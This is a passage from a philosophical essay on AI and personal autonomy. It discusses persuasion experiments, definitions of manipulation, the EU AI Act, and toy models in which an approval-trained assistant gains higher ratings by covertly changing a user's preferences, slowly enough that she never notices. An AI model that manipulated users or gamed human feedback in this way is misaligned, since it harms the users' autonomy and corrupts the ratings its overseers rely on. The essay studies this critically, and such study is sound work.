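Whatever the mechanism, it isn't peculiar to AI, because debaters who made more claims were also more persuasive. It is more plausible that people in these conversations used their judgment, but had too little time to use it well, than that the claims bypassed it. If thirty-seven quick claims bypass a person's judgment, a fast-talking debater does the same to a lesser degree, and it would be odd to say that everyone a debater has convinced holds an opinion that isn't their own. Mara in ARGUED is better placed than these people because she checked her reasons.

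The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people notice when an AI system is influencing them.

These studies give more evidence than earlier ones about how long the effects last. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three studies rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the main studies in advance, but not this follow-up.

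A fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

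So most of a single conversation's effect on an attitude wears off, even when nobody tries to undo it. That counts against calling such attitudes unsheddable in Mele's sense. It also suggests that Mara could learn something by not talking to the system for a year, since her contentment in STEERED and DRIFT might partly depend on the conversations continuing. But her conversations went on for a decade, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. A town may also stop holding meetings within a few weeks of a persuasive campaign, and the meetings will still be gone after the opinions that led to that decision have faded.

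### What daily users say they gain

Many people who use AI systems every day say the systems help them follow their own judgment, whereas the evidence so far has mostly concerned ways the systems might lead people away from it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their use of chatbots and then talked with the researchers for about two hours, at home or at work. Google paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

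Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. One businesswoman said that using AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%. She kept using her chatbot even after it said it would produce a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to do so. Another participant credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while some who were already secure and confident reported none.

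On a theory like Frankfurt's, this endorsement matters a good deal, because these people had thought about their use of AI, often critically, and wanted to continue. They could still be wrong about what it was doing for them. Beacock and colleagues note that some gains may be illusory, or may be greater confidence without any new skill. One participant, Travis, was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data but had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb". The researchers also chose active daily users, so the sample would have excluded people who had tried chatbots and disliked the effect on their lives.

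Benson would be more concerned about a participant called Lila, who kept asking ChatGPT to revise her emails and then blamed herself for the wasted time. She said that whatever it produced was far better than anything she could write. This is roughly the loss of self-trust that Benson and McLeod think undermines autonomy. But Lila also said she had thought this way about herself all her life, so the chatbot may have confirmed her self-doubt without causing it.

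The gains in people's sense of influence were limited. Some felt better able to deal with institutions, like a father who had learned enough about autism to question his son's clinicians. But people generally didn't feel any more able to affect government, the labour market or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

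This resembles the comfortable loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, but Elsa is only resigned to it and hasn't come to prefer it. The interviews show that a person can feel more capable in her own life while feeling powerless in public matters. They don't show that feeling more capable makes anyone mind that powerlessness less, which would have to happen for Elsa to end up like Mara.

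### The missing long-term evidence

None of these studies measures how people's wish for influence changes over months or years. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up for as long as ten months, but they asked whether people agreed with a policy, not whether they wanted a say in it. Beacock and colleagues asked people to look back on their use of AI and had no record of what those people wanted before they started using it.

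*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. Participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month. The researchers then interviewed them while revealing in stages how Day worked, including its strategies for steering the conversation. This is close to the informed reflection that Christman describes, but with real people instead of imagined ones. However, the study was about who seemed to control the conversations, and a month is short compared with Mara's ten years.

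To find out whether AI systems lead people to want less influence, researchers would have to question the same people about a particular decision before and after a system took it over. They would need to ask whether people would want the decision back if it were really theirs to make, as with Mara in SHRUNKEN, and not only whether they were satisfied. They would also need a similar town that had kept its meetings for comparison, because people's interest in local budgets might fade over ten years anyway.

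## Whether shaping without a manipulator counts

Several theories of autonomy require that nobody has manipulated the person. Dworkin's 1976 condition rules out decisive influence by others, and Christman includes manipulation among the things that distort reflection. The system's operator is an obvious manipulator in STEERED, but there is no manipulator in DRIFT, even though the conversations could be the same in both cases.

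Prunkl, in *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, sorts AI's threats to autonomy by whether they affect authenticity or agency. She adds that people have discussed online manipulation a good deal and adaptive preferences much less. She also distinguishes AI systems that take on the role of an agent from those that people use as tools. In STEERED, the system is the operator's tool. DRIFT is harder to classify, because nobody was using the system to change Mara's mind, and it isn't clear that what the system did counts as manipulation.

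### Three definitions of manipulation

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that they also require the manipulator to hide the influence on purpose. The operator in STEERED did that. In DRIFT, Mara doesn't know how the ratings affected the system's answers, but nobody concealed it from her, and the developers might gladly have explained it if she had asked. By this definition, only STEERED is manipulation. But the definition has trouble with open manipulation, such as when a father sighs to his children that he will just spend Christmas alone, because he is hiding nothing from them.

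Robert Noggle's 1996 definition covers the father. Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for example that beliefs should be true and that emotions should suit the situation. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own. If the operator thinks residents ought to be upset about losing their say, and tunes the system to keep them from being upset, she is manipulating them. If she sincerely thinks the loss is trivial and calm is the right response, she isn't manipulating them, because she is trying to give them feelings she regards as appropriate. It seems odd that the same secret tuning could be manipulation by one operator and not by another, although the definition captures a kind of contempt that only the first operator shows. DRIFT doesn't count as manipulation either way, since nobody was trying to affect how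 residents felt about the meetings.

Michael Klenk's 2022 definition requires less of the manipulator. He thinks manipulators are above all careless. They want someone to think, feel or do something, and they don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. STEERED qualifies, because the operator wanted residents to be content and didn't mind whether they had reason to be. DRIFT partly qualifies. The developers wanted residents to approve of the answers and trained for approval whether or not an answer revealed any reasons, so on Klenk's definition they may have manipulated Mara into giving high ratings. But her change of heart about the meetings was a side effect that they never aimed at.

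DRIFT does not clearly manipulate Mara out of her wish for a say under any of the three definitions. One response is that these definitions suit AI systems badly because philosophers developed them with human manipulators in mind.

### Influence without intention

Graff defends that response for social media. He imagines Alice, whose feed in the evening shows her several photos of friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, because the company's algorithm has learned that this sequence gets people like her to click. She buys two tickets. If that was manipulation, and manipulation requires an intention, someone must have had the intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully managed to reveal them. Its employees can plausibly say that none of them foresaw the effect. Few people would want the argument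 to depend on the algorithm having intentions.

If manipulation didn't require intention, the definition would cover too many cases. In a variation on the story, Alice has been scrolling through the same photos when her friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert. She already feels left out, so his message affects her just as the advertisement did, but he didn't know how she felt and hasn't manipulated her.

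Pepp and colleagues, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), propose a condition that separates the two. Something manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in that way partly explains why it occurs. The feed meets this condition because it is arranged to produce clicks, but Brandon's message doesn't, because he would have sent it even if Alice had been cheerful. The condition doesn't require anyone to have a mind. DRIFT is harder to classify. The system confirmed Mara's relief because confirming people wins approval, so it meets the condition for manipulating her into approving. Whether it also meets the condition for manipulating her into giving up the meetings depends on whether the *change* in her helped to earn the ratings, which is unclear from the story.

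Graff thinks such explanations are often impossible to find in a complex learning system, and that a company shouldn't escape criticism just because nobody can explain its algorithm. He proposes treating the influence as a form of negligence, which is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could have refrained. The developers in DRIFT could be guilty of this even though they meant no harm.

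That seems a sensible way to judge developers, but it doesn't tell us whether Mara's preference is her own, since careless developers might be lucky and careful ones unlucky. To decide that, Graff relies on two conditions of autonomy: a person must be able to respond to genuine reasons, and the reasons she acts on must fit her wider commitments. If the system's agreement changed Mara's mind, it did so without giving her a reason, so her preference is in doubt under the first condition. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because after ten years her commitments may have changed along with the preference.

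### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four signs of manipulation by an AI system: whether training gives the system an *incentive* to influence people, whether it acts with *intent*, whether the influence is *covert*, and whether the influence does *harm*.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score in training. The system in STEERED has this incentive by design, since the operator tuned it for contentment. The system in DRIFT certainly has an incentive to please Mara, but that doesn't by itself give it an incentive to change her. A café that learns she likes strong coffee has an incentive to make it strong, but not to alter her taste.

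For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent, roughly, if it behaves as though it were pursuing the incentive. This definition doesn't assume that the system has any inner experience. One might test for intent by having Mara resist. If she began to miss the meetings and the system tried one approach after another until she stopped missing them, that would be evidence of intent. If it kept producing the same agreeable phrases whether or not they worked, that would look more like a habit left over from training. The test could come out either way in both cases. Even in STEERED, the system might have only the habit, and the intent might be entirely the operator's.

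The influence is covert in both cases, in that Mara is unaware of how the system is affecting her. Harm is the hardest mark to apply. The budgets are equally good in every version, so the harm would have to be the loss of her say or of a preference that was her own. If it is the latter, we need to know whether her new preference is her own before we can say whether she was harmed, so we can't use harm to decide whether the preference is her own.

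Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly, whether or not the change is harmful. DRIFT could therefore involve manipulation with no human manipulator if the system had an incentive to change Mara and acted on it.

### How training on approval can reward changing the user

Developers can train a conversational system on approval by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Nobody has to specify what makes an answer good. But the system can get higher ratings either by giving answers that suit the person better or by changing the person so that she likes its answers more.

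Whether the training rewards pleasing Mara as she is or making her easier to please depends partly on which ratings count towards an answer's score. If only the answer's own rating counts, the training favours whatever pleases her today. She may change as a result, but the training gives no credit for that. If ratings from later conversations also count, an answer she dislikes today can still score well by making her easier to please next year.

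The essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes how this could happen with AI assistants. People can't completely specify what they want, so an assistant has to guess, and its guesses also come true if people's goals shift to match them. According to the essay, these shifts are likely to simplify what people want, because simpler wants are easier to predict. For example, a resident who is just content is easier to predict than one who is torn between a free evening and a say in the budget.

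Some evidence suggests that recommender systems can have the long-sighted kind of incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), discussed in *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), found that such systems readily promote polarised political content early on, so that users will accept more of their recommendations later. The study used simulated users, so it shows that a learning system can discover this strategy, but not how well the strategy would work on people.

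### A model in which the person's preferences can change

The usual mathematical model of such training is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and a fixed reward function $R(s,a)$ scores the action. Training adjusts the system to raise its total score. Because the reward function is fixed, the model can't represent a person whose standards change partway through.

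Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's standards to the state. A parameter $\theta$ records which reward function she currently has, and a transition rule

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

gives the probability of her next state and her next reward function. Since the rule depends on $a$, the system's action can alter her reward function. One natural objective is then to add up the rewards as she gives them:

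$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the system answers Mara twice. It can *inform* her, by setting out what the town gains and loses without the meetings, or *soothe* her. At the start she wants a say. She rates an informative answer 6 out of 10 and a soothing one 3. One soothing answer is enough to make her content, and a contented Mara rates informative answers 3 and soothing ones 10. Informing her leaves her preferences as they were. (Real preferences don't turn over in one conversation, but the arithmetic works the same way when the change is slow.)

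| What the system does | Total of ratings as she gives them | Total by her original preferences | Total by the preferences she ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs her twice | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Soothes her twice | 3 + 10 = 13 | 6 | 20 |

Mixing the two kinds of answer gives a total rating of 9 or less from Mara, so a system that maximises her ratings will soothe her on both days. It accepts a bad rating on the first day because soothing her changes her preferences, which leads to a higher rating on the second. By her original preferences, soothing her twice is half as good as informing her. The calculation does not include any intention to mislead her.

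An obvious remedy is to make the system short-sighted, so that it optimizes only the next rating. It would then inform Mara, because she would rate an informative answer 6 and a soothing one 3. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can help, but only partially, and DRIFT suggests one reason. If early relief would make Mara rate a soothing answer 7 from the start, the short-sighted system would soothe her too, and she would still change.

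Another remedy is to judge everything by her original preferences, which would lead the system to inform her in the example. But this standard counts against ARGUED as much as STEERED, because in both she ends up wanting something she used to rank lower. Judging by her final preferences instead makes changing her look even better than before, because it gives soothing 20 points.

A more cautious standard permits only what is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might have. If she would rate a day of silence 5 under either set, two silent days score 10 under both. Informing her twice scores 12 under her original preferences but 6 under the contented ones, while soothing her twice scores 6 under the original preferences and 20 under the contented ones. Every other combination also scores below 10 under at least one set, so the system may never speak to her.

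Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each either leans towards unwelcome influence or is too risk-averse. This isn't surprising, since a standard has to give some of a person's preferences authority over others, and the model includes no theory of which ones deserve it. The model's important result for DRIFT is that a system can have a systematic incentive to change what someone wants even when no person intended it to.

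### The dispute over unnoticed value shifts

Buijsman and colleagues argue that such changes can undermine autonomy whatever the developers intended. They focus on people who use AI systems to help make decisions, such as doctors reading scans. They think authenticity requires, at a minimum, that a person be able, at least in principle, to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits her practical identity, which they understand much as Christman does. If she misses many small shifts, she may end up with values she would have rejected.

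Besides the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, their evidence includes a study by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. They made more errors than people working without help, and the errors matched the system's bias. They kept making more errors in a second task without the system. Participants who had trusted the system more made more errors.

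This evidence could support the conclusion better. Misclassifying an image is a mistake, not a change of values, and the writing experiments found that most people didn't notice the assistant's bias, not that they couldn't. As stated, the condition requires only that awareness be possible in principle. Mara may well satisfy it in DRIFT, since somebody could tell her how the training worked. If the condition instead requires her to actually notice, it will disqualify many ordinary changes in preferences. A man who moves to a seaside town may care less about his career after five years without ever noticing the change, and it would be strange to say that the move had taken away his autonomy.

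Buijsman and colleagues could answer that they are worried about unnoticed shifts that conflict with a person's core values. The man by the sea may always have cared more about his family than his career. But if the conflict is what makes a shift harmful, being unaware of the shift matters mainly because it keeps the person from finding the conflict and acting on it.

They also suggest that people outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures are most at risk. ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms and opinions, so a user from another country who gradually absorbs them is more likely than an American to acquire values that conflict with her practical identity.

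Ron Aboodi, a philosopher at LMU Munich, replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision–Support? A WEIRD Concern* (2025). According to Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez's *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), he claims that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but aren't in their own right, and that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures.

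On the first claim, DRIFT would be no worse than living by the sea unless the system or its developers had manipulated Mara. Aboodi's earlier work with Shlomo Cohen suggests a defence of this claim. They argue that manipulation can disrespect a person's *deliberative project*, her continuing effort to run her life by committing to certain ideals, plans and policies and keeping to them. Only someone capable of respect can disrespect a person, so a chance influence can't. But in an earlier paper on education, Aboodi describes the danger as manipulation *hindering* the development or fulfilment of students' deliberative projects, even when the teacher means well and deceives nobody. An approval-trained system could hinder Mara's project in a similar way. She had committed herself to taking part in the town's decisions, and years of agreeable conversation weakened that commitment. If the hindrance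 is bad for her when a well-meaning teacher causes it, it isn't obvious why it would stop being bad for her when nobody causes it.

Aboodi needn't think that relying on AI systems is harmless. In another 2025 paper, he argues that schools should teach students to think critically about AI because an artificial adviser might mislead people when the stakes are high. He doesn't assume there that autonomy or authenticity is valuable in itself. But Mara's case stipulates that the budgets are equally good, which removes most of the worry about being misled.

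The second claim is harder to assess. Plenty of people live in communities where being true to oneself matters less than keeping faith with one's family or religion, and they may still object to an AI system changing their values. A grandmother who learns that her grandchildren have absorbed foreign attitudes from a chatbot may be horrified by the break with the family's way of life without ever thinking about their authenticity. Her complaint is different from the one that Buijsman and colleagues make on her behalf. If AI systems do spread American values, the importance of personal authenticity is presumably one of them.

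In their rejoinder, subtitled *More than Manipulation*, Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can become alienated from their identity through changes they don't notice, and that designers of AI systems should account for this. They also cite evidence that language models align with American cultural values as a reason for special concern about other cultures. This partly answers the cultural objection. Even if only some people care about authenticity, they can live anywhere, and those whose values differ most from the ones built into a system have the most to lose.

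The two sides may disagree less than their exchange suggests, because they seem to use "manipulation" differently. In their original paper, Buijsman and colleagues described the gradual erosion of authenticity as a worrying type of manipulation that is harder to detect and repair than most. If Aboodi accepted a definition like that of Pepp and colleagues, he could agree that some unintended shaping is objectionable and still say that it is objectionable because it is manipulative. The two sides still disagree about cases that involve no manipulation on anybody's definition.

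### Replacing the manipulator with a chance machine

The philosopher Derk Pereboom gives such a case in his argument that if earlier causes determine everything we do, nobody is morally responsible in the sense of deserving blame. He begins with Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists manipulate into deciding to kill someone. Most people think Plum isn't responsible. Pereboom then makes the causes of Plum's decision more and more ordinary and argues that Plum never becomes responsible. Critics object that the first case differs from ordinary life because other people are controlling Plum. So Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, has no designer, and affects Plum exactly as they did. He says Plum is still not responsible.

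Suppose, similarly, that nobody tuned the system in STEERED, but a fault in a data centre changed the same settings by the same amount. Mara has the same conversations and becomes just as content. The fault hasn't manipulated her, and resenting it would be silly. But it is very hard to see why her contentment would now be any more her own. Either it was already hers in STEERED, as Frankfurt would say, or it wasn't hers for some reason other than the operator's intention.

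This counts against the view that a preference's authenticity depends on whether someone intended to produce it, but it doesn't show that Mara's preference in DRIFT is inauthentic. McKenna's hard-line reply to manipulation cases also applies here, since someone who is sure that the fault left her preference authentic can conclude that the operator did too. And Pereboom's machine determines what Plum decides, whereas an AI system that talks to Mara only makes some conclusions more likely.

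Intention still affects what happens when someone resists. An operator who wants residents to be content will try another method if the first one fails, while a fault won't, so in STEERED Mara faces somebody who can adjust to her resistance. Garnett, who measures autonomy by how hard it is for others to subject a person to their wills, would say that this makes her less autonomous than she is in the case of the fault, even if she ends up with the same preference. The same difference could separate two forms of DRIFT. A system that merely agrees with her is like the fault, while one that keeps changing tactics until she is content is more like the operator.

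### Other people's intentions and judgments of blame

Our reactions to these cases may depend on intention more than they should. In *Manipulating Morality*, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) ran five studies on how people judge someone who does wrong under constraints that a third party created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had intended the wrongful act, but only when the act matched the intention precisely. The results best supported the explanation that participants saw the third party as controlling the wrongdoer. They counted against the explanations that blame simply shifts from the wrongdoer to the third party and that the wrongdoer seemed more tightly constrained.

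If people judge authenticity as they judge blame, they will think Mara's preference is less her own in STEERED than in DRIFT, because only in STEERED did somebody plan the result. They might also think it more her own if the operator had wanted residents to be content only with the roads, and their contentment with losing their say had been an unintended effect. It would be strange for authenticity to depend on what the operator intended. But it is reasonable to care about control, so the reaction isn't simply a mistake. It may be a good guide to who has power over Mara, but not to whether her preference is her own.

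The experiments don't settle this, because they concern blame for wrongful acts and Mara has done nothing wrong. But they are a reason to be cautious about the intuition that DRIFT is harmless because nobody meant it to happen, since people would probably have that intuition whether or not intention matters to authenticity.

### Objective and effect in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have had to decide how much intention should matter. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have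 made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can't defend itself by showing that it never aimed at the distortion. But "purposefully" still applies to the technique, so on a literal reading DRIFT might escape the ban, because nobody chose flattery as a technique. The European Commission reads the provision more broadly in its 2025 guidelines on the ban. It notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, and gives an example close to DRIFT, in which the system games the human feedback used to train it.

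The requirement of significant harm may matter more than either phrase. Since the budgets are no worse, a lawyer for the operator could argue that even STEERED harms nobody. The prosecution would have to persuade a court that losing one's say in local government, or one's wish for it, is a significant harm in itself. The ban also concerns decisions and behaviour, so a preference that changed without leading Mara to decide anything would fall outside it. In DRIFT, she may never have made an identifiable decision.

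### What would move each side

Someone who agrees with Aboodi could test his first claim by asking people who have been through such a change. Researchers could give volunteers a slanted assistant for several months and then show each of them how their views had moved. They would tell half that a company had planned the slant and half that it was an accident of training. If both groups disowned their new views about equally often, intention would seem not to matter much to whether people regard a preference as their own, and a defender of Aboodi would have to explain why the second group's complaint was mistaken. If only the first group disowned their views, that would suggest that people mind being manipulated more than they mind having changed. Running the study in several countries would provide some evidence about the cultural claim, provided the researchers also asked people what bothered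 them and didn't offer "inauthentic" as the only answer.

A more serious objection to Buijsman and colleagues, which no experiment can settle, is that their condition makes the man by the sea inauthentic too. They could answer it by identifying something an AI system does to people that sea air doesn't, and the formal model suggests a candidate. A system trained on people's long-run approval tends to change them in ways that make them approve of it, while sea air has no such tendency. An accidental change in Mara's values could just as easily have made her keener on the meetings, but changes that come from such training tend to make her easier to please. This difference would give Buijsman and colleagues a reason to object to some unintended shaping without objecting to every unnoticed change.

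It would also narrow their claim. If an assistant passed on American attitudes only because its training data contained a lot of American writing, it would have no incentive to change anyone, and its influence would be more like a foreign film's.

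## When the standards of judgment were shaped by the same systems

Mara has talked with the AI system for years by the time she takes Christman's test. Those conversations may have changed how much she thinks a say in the budget should matter to her, and she would use that standard to judge her change of heart. Frankfurt's higher-order endorsement has the same problem.

Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, argues that Christman's theory gives people no way to question their own settled character and values. She thinks procedural theories can usually deal with an isolated case of manipulation or coercion, but not with influences like racism and sexism, which affect a person's general development. A system that Mara talks with every week for ten years could well be such an influence.

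### A standard that moves with the preference

A small calculation shows how this could defeat a test for alienation. All the numbers in it are invented. Let $w$ be the weight Mara gives to having a say, from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the weight she thinks it deserves when she reflects. Both start at 0.8. Each year her conversations with the system move $s$ a tenth of the way to 0.2, and then $w$ moves half of the way to the new $s$:

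$$s_t = s_{t-1} + 0.1\,(0.2 - s_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + 0.5\,(s_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose Mara feels alienated from an attitude, roughly in Christman's sense of wanting to be rid of it, once $w$ and $s$ differ by at least 0.1.

| Year | Her standard, $s$ | The weight she gives to having a say, $w$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
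| 10 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

After 20 years, Mara has lost most of her interest in having a say, but the gap has never exceeded 0.05, so the test never detects the change. Suppose instead that brainwashers cut $w$ to 0.2 overnight and leave $s$ alone. Mara ends up caring about as little as she does after the gradual change, but the gap is 0.6. She is horrified at herself, and the test detects the change.

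The result depends on how fast $s$ moves. If it moved three tenths of the way to 0.2 each year, the gap would reach 0.11 in the second year and Mara would notice. An operator who monitored residents' discomfort could prevent this by slowing the change. In DRIFT nobody would have to plan the slowdown, because residents would probably give low ratings to answers that made them uneasy, and the training would then favour slower change.

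In every year after the start, $w$ is slightly higher than $s$. So any discomfort Mara felt would be about still caring more than she thinks she should. She might feel a little silly for missing the meetings.

Comparing $w$ with Mara's original standard of 0.8 would detect a problem in the third year. But like any test based on her original preferences, it would also count against her in ARGUED.

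### What the calculation leaves out

The arithmetic doesn't represent reasons, so the standard falls in the same way whether Mara hears sound arguments or flattery. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether her final preference is her own. It shows only that the absence of alienation is weak evidence of autonomy when the standard may have changed too.

The calculation also gives Mara only one standard. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through goals and personal commitments to abstract values. The abstract values tend to change more slowly. The system might change what Mara thinks about budget meetings without affecting her belief that people should have a say in how others spend their money. She could then use that belief to criticise her new attitude, if she connected the two.

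Choices can also shape the standards by which people judge them. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Mara might lower her standard because she has been staying at home, rather than the reverse.

Finally, Christman's test involves learning about the past, which could disturb Mara even if her present attitudes agree. She may remember how much the meetings used to mean to her, but she would react to that memory with her present standard and might only wonder why she had taken drains so seriously.

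Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems change people's preferences over time. Among other things, they think the changes should be coherent, reflectively endorsed, well grounded in knowledge, and subject to limits on manipulation. Mara's invented decline is coherent, and she would endorse it in any year we asked. It could still violate the other requirements, but to find out we have to look at what the system did, not at how Mara feels about it.

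Garnett and Mele also look beyond Mara's present attitudes, so both can ask how $s$ fell. In the calculation, she used her judgment to bring $w$ into line with $s$, so any bypassing must have happened when the system changed $s$. To find it, we would have to look through years of conversations about what matters in life, many of which may not have mentioned the budget.

### When the system supplies the facts or joins in the thinking

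Mara might learn about her history from the system itself. If its account left out too much, her calm reaction to it wouldn't show that her preference was autonomous, because Christman requires an adequate description. She could reflect again on a better description, perhaps from an engineer who had seen the training records.

Claims about Mara herself are harder to check. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses AI advisers that learn a user's values and help her live by them. He cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and suggests that it could extend to what machines tell people about their own values. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about herself, and the claim may then come true. If the system told Mara that she had never much enjoyed the meetings, she might stop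 thinking of them fondly, and in a few years the claim would be accurate. An accurate account of her present values wouldn't reveal that the claim was false when the system made it. Her old letters might, but only if she trusted them over the system.

The system could also take part in her reflection. Suppose she learns about the tuning in STEERED and asks the system whether she is right to be upset. Getting help doesn't by itself distort her reflection, since people often discuss bad news with friends, who aren't neutral either. Christman requires her to reflect under varied conditions, so she could talk to the system one evening, to her sister the next, and then think it over alone on a long walk. If she is calm only when she talks to the system, her acceptance isn't stable enough to pass Christman's test. Being calm every time would show that the system didn't just soothe her that evening,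 but over the years it may still have changed what she finds upsetting.

### Where a first standard comes from

Mara had a standard before the system changed it, but Ines has no earlier standard to compare with her present one. If we put Ines into the calculation, her $w$ and $s$ have both been about 0.2 for as long as she has had them, so there has never been a gap between them.

All children get their first standards from other people. *Educating for Autonomy* (Abdullayeva, 2020) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher of education Richard Peters about how values can become children's own if adults have to instill them without the children's understanding or agreement. Peters wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Small children can't follow the reasons for most rules, so adults have to teach the rules partly by habit, and the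 ideas they pass on are the adults' own.

Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, compares a person to a state. An addiction or a phobia can take control from a person's own goals and values, much as a usurper seizes power from inside a state. The comparison only works if there is already a legitimate government. Mara's old commitments filled that role, but Ines had no goals or values yet at birth that could be usurped.

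Abdullayeva explains that Noggle deals with the puzzle by rejecting what he calls the *ab initio* requirement, which says that a value can be authentic only if it derives from something in the person that was already authentic. A newborn has nothing authentic to start from, so under this requirement nobody could have an authentic value unless they had created themselves, which would require existing before they existed. Noggle concludes that a person's first settled set of values is authentic even if her upbringing was bad. His example is Oppressed Olivia, whose parents and society taught her that women are naturally subservient and whose deepest wish is to be a housewife. We can be outraged at how they raised her, he says, but they didn't suppress a better self, because there was no other Olivia. Brainwashing an adult is different because it replaces a self that already exists.

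On this view, Ines's preference is her own, and apparently would be even if the operator had secretly tuned the system throughout her childhood. The same tuning could make Mara's preference inauthentic. This difference is awkward, but some theory of upbringing has to allow for it, or no child could get her values from anyone.

Noggle's view of later changes applies less clearly to Mara's case. He holds that a change in someone's core values preserves their authenticity if it comes from a need to resolve tensions among those values. A system could bring about such a change over time by occasionally reminding Mara that the meetings kept her from her family, then leaving her to settle the conflict. The tension would be real and she would resolve it herself, but the system would have determined which of her many tensions she thought about.

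Abdullayeva objects that Olivia can't be autonomous if her upbringing left her unable to resist her wish to be submissive. She thinks a child's first values are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child is old enough to take a view of them, so she doesn't have to approve whatever values a parent instils. But Ines is old enough, and she endorses her preference by the only standards she has. If her endorsement isn't enough, we need something else to assess it by.

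### Judging an upbringing by what it makes possible

An alternative is to consider what the child will be able to do as an adult. Cuypers and Haji (2008), in *Educating for well-being and autonomy*, argue that having desires and beliefs that are "truly our own" is connected to well-being through the freedom that moral responsibility requires. Under a criterion that Cuypers gave in 2009, quoted by Abdullayeva, a child's first set of beliefs and desires is authentic, for the purposes of responsibility, if it includes whatever she will need to be a morally responsible adult, includes nothing that would undermine this, and came to her by methods that don't undermine it.

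Ines probably passes, because without caring who sets the budget she can still keep promises, know when she has hurt someone, and be fairly blamed for it. She might fail in one area if her education had left her unable to see public decisions as anybody's responsibility. If the town cut help for disabled residents and it didn't occur to her that she could object, it would be hard to hold her responsible for keeping quiet.

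Abdullayeva thinks this criterion ties autonomy too closely to morality, since someone could autonomously devote her life to art or money. She relies instead on a child's right to an open future, which she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. This right requires adults to keep a child's key options open until she can choose among them. Olivia's upbringing violated it because it left her able to want only one kind of life.

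A say in public decisions is plausibly one of the key options. The town took that say from Ines when it gave the budget to the system, which reduced her influence but doesn't affect whether her preference is her own. Her education matters more, because it might have left her unable to take an interest in having a say even if the town offered her one. Abdullayeva acknowledges that an open future makes authentic choices possible but doesn't guarantee them, so Ines's preference could be inauthentic even if she had an open future.

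### Whether growing up with an AI tutor is ordinary

Suppose an AI tutor taught Ines to read and later answered most of the questions she would otherwise have asked her mother. Historical theories have to exempt ordinary upbringing from the influences that undermine autonomy, but it is unclear whether Ines's upbringing counts as ordinary.

It might soon be common for AI systems to shape both people's preferences and the standards they use to judge them, but how common this is can't be what matters. The conditioning in *Walden Two* wouldn't become harmless if every town raised its children that way. Good intentions aren't decisive either, since Olivia's parents may have loved her very much.

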